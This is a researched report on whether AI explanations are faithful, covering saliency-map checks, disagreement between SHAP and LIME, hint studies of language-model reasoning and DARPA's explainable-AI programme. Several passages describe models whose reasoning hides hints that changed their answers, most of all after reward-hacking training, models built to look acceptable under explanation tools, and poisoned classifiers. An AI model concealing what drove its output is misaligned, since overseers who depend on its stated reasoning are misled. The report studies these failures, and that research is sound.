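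Some tests are also too easy for certain methods. One test checks whether the numbers in an explanation add up to the change in the output, and SHAP's numbers do so by design.

Removing inputs can also create applicants unlike any in the training data, as shuffling does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict what happens when the input is altered, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs altered in that way. Most credit models would fail the second condition because they were not trained on applications with missing income.

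### Randomising the model

Researchers have often favoured saliency maps for their visual appeal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

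Guided backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values along the way, produced almost the same map throughout, as did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Plain gradients passed the test, and so did ordinary GradCAM, which works from one of the network's later layers.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomising. But the map no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, a change that could easily be missed by eye. When Adebayo and colleagues took these positive and negative signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the randomising began.

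They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, until the networks got more than 95% of the training images right by memorising them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a trained model. A doctor who sees the outline of a lung highlighted on an X-ray might take it as evidence that the model examined the lung, but the map would have looked the same for a model that had learned nothing.

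Later work weakened the test, though not the warning against judging maps by their appearance. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task, and that guided backpropagation also passed on tasks designed to control for this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can easily get high scores, and that randomising the top layers leaves much of the strong activity below them in place, so even a good map should keep some of its shape. The scores are a poor way to rank methods, and passing the test proves little, though failing it is still a reason for suspicion.

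*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into patterns that people can label. In many settings, the patterns scored about as well on common quality measures when the model's weights were random as when it was trained. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the labelled patterns reflect anything the model learned.

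### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal where, according to one method, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal and, according to another, it weighed against it.

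The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, perhaps because it has 20 inputs instead of 7. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

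Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time. Some gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as the theory behind a method or how recent its paper was. Others picked the explanation that matched their intuition, which is risky when the aim is to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected.

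The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven of the 12 had personal rules and five had no method, while the other two participants suggested measuring faithfulness. The figure is too uncertain to apply to practitioners in general, but it shows that some experienced users had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations.

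Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For example, suppose a credit model subtracts one point of risk for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant's income is exactly average. SHAP gives her income zero points because it compares her income with the average. A gradient shows that a higher income would lower her risk, which is the information she needs if she is thinking of asking for a raise.

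*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit-risk models. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A language model then wrote explanations from only the top four inputs. The top five accounted for 67% of the total attribution, so these explanations left out at least 33% of it.

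*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it. A bank would then not have to choose between conflicting letters, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that someone can build a model to look acceptable when examined with methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### Hints that change an answer

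A language model's written reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not evidence of a faithful explanation. When models had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

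Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One cited a Stanford professor's opinion, another claimed that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, and a third gave an answer that someone had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

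These rates depend on how researchers word the hints and classify the answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The 69.7% comes from asking another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The rate was 82.6% under a different procedure, which searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. For the hint that gave a professor's opinion, the rate was 54% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning and 97% under the word-search procedure. A word search can count a response that mentions the professor but presents its answer as the result of independent calculation, even though that response doesn't tell the reader why the model chose the answer.

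Users who see only the final answer may learn even less about what influenced it. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and short answers leave things out. Either way, if a colleague had typed "probably a refusal" at the top of a loan file, a loan officer who read only the chatbot's final recommendation might never learn that the note had swayed it.

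A model asked to explain an output may not mention what caused it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their outputs. When asked about the change, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text, even when it was obviously responsible.

Models also give unfaithful explanations when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

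### How a model added two numbers

A more direct check compares a model's explanation with its internal calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The study used circuit tracing, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns and traces how they influence each other and the output.

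When the model added 36 and 59, it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the approximate size of the answer, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but developed its own method of doing it.

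The account is unfaithful but still has some use. Someone who believed it would correctly predict 95 and the model's answers to most other sums, but would be more likely to mispredict its mistakes. If the model really carried digits, it should be especially reliable on a sum with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 54. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could be out by ten on that sum too.

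### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The schoolbook account would be at least partly faithful by this definition. The researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without.

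They measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations fix 30% of the mistakes (0.09 / 0.30). Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy improved by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Some explanations made predictions worse. All five predictors got the related case wrong for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

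Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictors more, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the substitutes provided around 90% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of why any capable model might give that answer, and relatively little came from knowledge specific to the model being explained.

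Researchers disagree about what models' small advantage in explaining themselves means. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own internal workings more accurately than other models could, though they could not always do so before training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format while an outside model has to translate. It therefore doesn't consider the advantage evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. Whichever view is right, a bank still needs to check whether the explanations are accurate.

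Larger models don't reliably give more faithful explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size within two families of open models, but saw no clear trend among commercial ones. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it mentioned hints. The three studies measured different things, so all of these results could be correct.

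*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects odd model behaviour in ordinary use and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had apparently suggested a range that the code didn't produce.

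Karvonen and colleagues then had another model predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, although in earlier tests all three had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other. The team did not test methods that alter a model's internal activity, so the result does not apply to those methods.

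Most of the models in these studies now have successors, and developers publish little about how faithful the newer models' explanations are. In November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each published some results but measured faithfulness differently, while Google DeepMind did not report such tests systematically.

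### Whether explanations may simplify

How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. A safety team that reads a model's reasoning to catch misconduct can tolerate a wrong account of how the model adds numbers, as long as the reasoning reveals any plan to cheat. A researcher who wants to know how the model works needs the account of the addition to be right as well. A rejected applicant is somewhere in between, because she doesn't need to know every calculation but will act on the reasons she is given.

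According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that post hoc explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and someone applying to a bank can't tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin would have the bank use an interpretable model instead.

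Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that science is full of idealisations, which are deliberate simplifications that are false but useful. For example, the ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it explains very well why a sealed container may burst when heated. Fleisher argues that an explanation can similarly leave out or distort some of what a model does and still help people understand it. Sullivan accepts that idealisation is legitimate, but distinguishes it from explanations that deceive.

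Suppose the bank in the loan example uses a neural network and tells applicants by letter that each missed payment adds 8 points of risk. In fact, a missed payment adds between 7 and 9 points for people with more than two years of credit history, and 20 points for everyone else. The homeowner has ten years of history, so although the letter is slightly wrong, she can use it to predict to within a point how one fewer missed payment would affect her score.

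The same letter would badly mislead an applicant with one year of history and two missed payments. She would think the missed payments had added 16 points when they had added 40, and she might spend a year trying to increase her income when waiting for her credit history to lengthen would have helped far more. The simplification is safe for only some applicants, and the bank has to run the model on altered applications to find out which ones. If the model were interpretable, any regulator could read the two-year rule in it.

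This makes Rudin's argument fairly strong for lending, unless the complicated model is much more accurate. Krishna and colleagues trained four models on the German credit data. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, was right for 74% of applicants, compared with 75% for a random forest, 70% for a neural network and 69% for gradient-boosted trees. With only 200 applicants in the test, these differences could easily be chance. A bank with millions of past loans might gain more from a complicated model, but it should have to demonstrate the gain before asking applicants to rely on approximate reasons.

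Rudin's argument is harder to apply to a chatbot that summarises contracts, because nobody can write a short list of rules that does the same job. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes attempts to build language models that are easier to interpret from the start. For most models in use, though, the choice is between an imperfect explanation and none. Fleisher's defence matters most here, but it only covers simplifications that get the important parts right, which rules out an explanation that omits the hint that changed the model's answer.

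### What faithfulness leaves out

A complete printout of the calculations in the bank's neural network would exactly match what the model does, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. If understanding is an ability, as Speith and colleagues hold, testing the model alone cannot measure whether the applicant has it.

The prediction tests come closer to measuring understanding, but they use language models as the readers. These models can read a long explanation in full within seconds, and they may have knowledge that a loan officer lacks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can also predict the output without using the explanation. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation helps to correct for this, but a 30% reduction in a language model's mistakes could correspond to a much larger or smaller benefit for a person, or to none.

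## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, spent four years funding AI systems that explain themselves and testing the explanations on people. It wanted the explanations to help users understand the systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can give users their reasons, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. David Gunning managed the programme at the time, and David Aha led its evaluation team.

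### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described two kinds of user. An intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from software needs to know why it picked out a particular activity. Someone testing an autonomous system needs to know how it makes decisions to judge when to use it on future missions. DARPA wanted both users to understand their systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively.

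In a presentation to prospective bidders, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that users have about AI systems. These are examples of what each could mean to an analyst whose software searches video for suspicious activity:

| Question | What the analyst might want to know |
|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | Why did it flag this video of two trucks? |
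| "Why not something else?" | Why did it label the scene as loading and not as a breakdown? |
| "When do you succeed?" | Is it reliable on footage shot in daylight? |
| "When do you fail?" | Does it miss trucks parked under trees? |
| "When can I trust you?" | Can I report this alert without watching the video? |
| "How do I correct an error?" | How do I stop it flagging the same rubbish lorry every week? |

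SHAP values and saliency maps are attempts to answer the first question, and counterfactual explanations come closest to answering the second. The other four questions depend on how the system behaves across many cases, so an analyst can't answer them from one explanation, however faithful it is.

DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call notional, meaning it shows an expected relationship rather than measurements.

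Because of this assumption, DARPA wanted a range of methods for future developers to choose from. Some teams would modify neural networks to learn features people could recognise. Others would make interpretable models more accurate, or approximate existing models with post hoc methods such as LIME.

Gunning expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11 teams to build systems, so at those rates their work would have cost roughly $35 million to $88 million over four years.

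### What the teams built

Five of the 11 teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. The data analysis teams built systems that classify events or answer questions about images, video and text. The autonomy teams built systems that control things like simulated drones and video game characters. These systems used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

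A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built a system that answers questions about pictures. The researchers matched individual units in a neural network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. It could also highlight parts of the picture, retrieve similar cases from its training data and give reasons against other possible answers.

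Rutgers University's method explains a model's decision by choosing a few training examples that best teach a person how the model reached it. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a face classified as angry. The user would see some faces that the model treats as similar and some that it treats as different.

The University of Texas at Dallas worked on interpretable models that use probability and logic, and tested them on videos of people cooking. The Palo Alto Research Center designed a map that divides a simulated drone's flight into segments and explains each one. Oregon State University designed an interface that let test pilots search through thousands of decisions by a game-playing system.

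A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It published its review of earlier research as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) and advised the other teams on how to test their explanations. The US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme.

### Four measures of success

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) set out the psychology team's approach to testing. The team expected a good explanation to satisfy users and improve their mental model (their understanding of how the system works). A better mental model should then help users perform better and trust the system appropriately. Any of these steps could fail, so the researchers needed to measure each one separately.

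Researchers measured satisfaction by asking users to rate an explanation. To test a user's mental model of the system, they could ask the user to predict what it would do in a new situation. Task performance was how well users did the job the system was supposed to help with, such as finding the right videos. Trust was appropriate if users relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

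One of the Berkeley team's experiments, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), used two self-driving programs of different quality in a simulator. Participants rated how much they trusted each program and could take control from it. The researchers counted trust as appropriate if people gave the better program higher trust ratings and took control from it less often.

Explanations can increase trust without making it more appropriate. Suppose an analyst receives 100 alerts, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, she accepts 70 of the correct alerts and 10 of the false ones; with them, she accepts 78 and 18. Her acceptance rate rises from 80% to 96%, but she still handles only 80 alerts correctly, because she accepts eight more false alerts as well as eight more correct ones.

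The other measures can diverge too. A saliency map that highlights a truck may satisfy the analyst even if it teaches her nothing about when the system fails. She may also understand the system well but perform no better, because the task was easy without help or because reading the explanations took too long.

Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. Users would work with an explainable system that gave full, partial or no explanations, or with a standard system that could not give explanations. The comparison with the standard system is important because a system built to be explainable might be less accurate. If users made the right decision 70% of the time with the explainable system when it gave no explanations, 75% when it did and 78% with the standard system, the explanations would have helped, but users would still do better with the standard system.

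Even satisfaction was difficult to measure with certainty. Hoffman and colleagues developed a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each item belonged in it. On a measure where 0 means that half of them agreed and 1 means that all did, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 among four overlapping groups. Two groups fell below the 0.50 threshold that the researchers cited.

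They then had eight students and junior researchers at their own institute use the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers had also deliberately made the bad explanations sparse and included irrelevant details and mistakes, so they were easy to spot and tested the scale less than fluent but wrong explanations would have.

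Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth), so a high satisfaction score is weak evidence that users do understand.

### A game player with nothing to explain

The most informative account of the experiments is *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from the team led by the research company Charles River Analytics. The team trained a system to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. The system seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning away at the last moment. The researchers wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", meaning that the system would have kept going if the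 enemy had not been there.

The explanations made no sense, and after a lot of debugging Druce and colleagues began to suspect the game-playing AI instead of the explanation method. When they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, the AI's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations but had no general rule for avoiding enemies.

Anyone watching the original game would probably have accepted the false explanation that the system was avoiding the enemy. Trying to explain the system still helped its developers because it exposed a weakness that did not show in the scores. The team found similar weaknesses in other reinforcement learning systems. Training on more varied situations helped. After training on 10,000 versions of a game called CoinRun, one type of system could handle 90% of new versions and another could handle 80%.

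The team used the strategy game StarCraft II for its main experiment with people. The first scenario was too complicated for anyone to learn about the AI in the hour available, so the team designed a simpler one. The player had ten marines in two groups and had to defend a base against waves of three enemies. The player could control both groups or hand one over to an AI.

The researchers deliberately made the AI perform badly in about a third of the waves. One hidden rule made it stop attacking and walk towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In the study, they played first alone, then with the AI, and then again after seeing explanations of what it did.

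After the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. The team found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Participants learned when to use the AI, and many also learned to prevent its failures, for example by luring enemies out of the bottom left of the map. This is good evidence that these participants understood the AI, because they could predict a failure and knew how to avoid it.

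But this study made it easier than usual for explanations to help. The AI's failures followed definite rules, whereas the Amidar player had no rule that an explanation could have revealed. Participants also had a guided tutorial, and they repeatedly read explanations aloud and reflected on them. A busy analyst is unlikely to get that much help, and someone who receives a refusal letter from a bank won't.

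Even with this help, some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it, insisting that it made no sense because no human would fail in that way. Others gave up on the AI after a few bad waves, or decided that it was "scared of the big enemies". Participants might have given accurate explanations low scores on a satisfaction questionnaire because the AI itself behaved strangely.

### What 12,700 participants showed

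Matt Turek took over the programme from Gunning in 2019. In a DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reports that 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, completed them on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

The total number of participants makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because they took part in many separate studies with different systems, tasks and questions. Having many crowd workers judge pictures of birds in one study can't make up for having few drone operators in another.

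Turek reports that users preferred AI systems that gave decisions with explanations over systems that gave only decisions. This preference, like user satisfaction, is weak evidence that users understood the systems.

Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This is encouraging, because a correct recommendation needs little explanation. However, Turek does not say how large any of these effects were. He also notes that the measures can change over time, so a result from a single session may not last.

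In two of Turek's examples, people did more than state a preference. In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. This suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm, although its answer may simply have been easier to predict than the condition was to identify. Measuring how much the examples helped would require a comparison with radiologists who had not seen them.

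The other example is a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give a wrong answer when a particular pattern appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the available automated systems. This is a practical success, although the comparison doesn't show how well the same person would have done without the tool.

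Berkeley researchers also let users advise a self-driving car through written rules. According to Turek, this increased trust significantly more than explanations alone. It also made the car safer, so at least some of the extra trust was probably justified. The result suggests that people want to be able to correct a system as well as understand it.

### What DARPA planned and what it got

The programme's managers and lead evaluator published a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021. They credit the programme with stimulating research on explainable AI, producing new methods and improving understanding of how to test them. They also acknowledge that two parts of the original plan did not work out.

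DARPA had planned for the teams to compete on common test problems in the second phase, with existing methods as a baseline. It dropped this plan because the managers thought exploring many approaches in different areas would be more valuable. That was reasonable for developing new ideas, but it made the results hard to compare. For example, Charles River's StarCraft experiment and Rutgers's study of medical images can't be used to determine which team's method explains better.

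The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring the design of each user study, including its task, participants and analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but a team could score highly even if its study found that an explanation didn't help.

The psychology team was also supposed to build a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work. The retrospective calls this "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. Developers therefore still have to test their explanations on people, which is slow and expensive.

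The managers report some evidence against the assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict. Berkeley's Guided Zoom technique checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training, and corrects some of its mistakes. Turek gives these accuracy figures:

| Images | Standard network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
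| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The technique removed between 11% and 15% of the errors, though it uses an explanation method inside the system, where no user needs to read the explanation. The figures show that research on explanation can make a model more accurate, but not whether a model that people can understand has to be less accurate.

The programme had mixed results on DARPA's three aims. Some users came to understand a system better, and the StarCraft players managed theirs more effectively. Appropriate trust is harder to assess, because the most prominent results are about what users preferred and how much they trusted the systems. DARPA had warned in 2016 that most methods of the time might not let users correct a system's mistakes. Berkeley's work on advice was a step towards this, but the retrospective describes systems that both give explanations and take advice as a future goal.

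The programme delivered a public software toolkit. On the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA had promised a library that others could refine for military or commercial use. The toolkit's website, XAITK, collects the teams' code and papers. But publishing the software doesn't show that any analyst now understands their system better.

The psychology team's satisfaction scale is still in use. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, used an eight-item version in which people rated how far they agreed that the explanation told them how the system works. Because the scale is quick and easy to administer, it is tempting to use it instead of testing what people learned.

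### Criticism from participants and others

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the psychology team. William Clancey had worked on MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that helped doctors diagnose infections. In a panel talk, Clancey (2019) recalled that MYCIN's developers used its explanations every day to improve its medical rules, and asked whether the explanations from DARPA's programme were understandable and useful. In *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Clancey and Robert Hoffman argued that researchers could learn from earlier work on intelligent tutoring systems, which had uncovered many of the same problems.

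Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), including Gary Klein, another member of the team, make a broader critique in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*. They object to "spoon feeding", in which a system delivers an explanation and the user is supposed to absorb it. They argue that people explain things to themselves by asking what would happen in other cases and looking for the system's limits. An analyst might learn more from trying altered videos than from reading the system's explanations.

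They also criticise the assumption that good explanations lead to a stable, appropriate level of trust. In their view, people always have a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and this mixture can change suddenly when a system makes a mistake that no human would make. The StarCraft players who gave up on the AI after a few failures fit this description.

The approach they criticise was partly their own. They attribute it to a computer science perspective, but it closely resembles the model that Gunning and Aha credit to the psychology team, with the same sequence from explanation to satisfaction, understanding and performance. The researchers seem to have changed their minds as they learned more about how people make sense of AI systems.

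Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues add in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the field has focused primarily on algorithms. A person can also learn about a system from a tutorial, a list of known failures or a conversation with a colleague who uses it. The guided tutorial in the StarCraft experiment may have contributed a good deal to the success of the explanations.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that people increasingly question the programme's legacy. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, which sorted explanations into seven levels, from basic features of the input to interactive systems that adapt to the user. Most of the systems were at the lower levels or were not interactive. The review covers the wider field, not just DARPA's teams, but it supports the psychology team's complaint.

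Some of Afroogh and colleagues' criticism of DARPA is less fair. They say the programme funded post hoc methods such as LIME, but DARPA's 2016 call for proposals already cited LIME as an existing example. They also say interpretable models became an afterthought. Post hoc methods did become much more popular, but interpretable models were one of the three strategies DARPA asked for.

Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes than try to explain a black box. This is sensible for many purposes, because a system that passes a thorough test may be safe to use even if nobody understands it. But if a test had found only that the StarCraft AI failed in a third of the waves, players would not have known which third. They needed to know about the enemy in the bottom left and the odd number of marines, whether from an explanation or a more detailed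 test.

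## Experiments on whether explanations help people understand and decide

Many researchers outside DARPA's programme have tested explanations with the same basic design. People do a task with advice from an AI system, some of them see an explanation of the advice, and the researchers compare how well each group does. These experiments measure what people can do, so they provide the most direct evidence on whether explanations lead to understanding.

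### What the experiments measure

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a typical experiment, in which participants decided whether to approve a series of loan requests. One group had no help, and a second saw an AI system's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: similar applicants, Shapley values, a rule or counterfactuals. Some of the AI's predictions were wrong, so the researchers could compare how people responded to good and bad advice.

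Researchers can score participants on three measures: how accurately they predict the model's output, how many of their final decisions are right, and overreliance, which is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that they accept.

Final decisions can improve even when overreliance gets worse. Suppose a loan officer without explanations accepts 80% of the AI's correct recommendations and half of its wrong ones. With explanations, she finds all the advice more convincing and accepts 90% of both kinds. Out of 100 decisions, she gets this many right:

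| | AI right in 90 cases | AI right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 77 | 68 |
| With explanations | 82 | 58 |

When the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, explanations appear to help the person using it, although she catches only one of its ten mistakes with them, compared with five without them. When the AI is right in only 60 cases, the same change in her behaviour means she makes ten fewer correct decisions.

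Many early experiments used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In such a study, an explanation can improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

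### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simple, visible model helps people more than a hidden one. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All four versions gave the same prices for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

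In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were clearly better than the others at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary flats, they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with a hidden formula. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were.

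The first experiment also included a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who did not, even though the formula showed how much each bathroom added. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

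Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they didn't notice the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Seeing a model's formula can therefore help people predict its output but make them worse at spotting its errors. A bank that tested only how well its loan officers predicted the model's output would not detect that they had become worse at spotting errors.

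### Explanations that persuade

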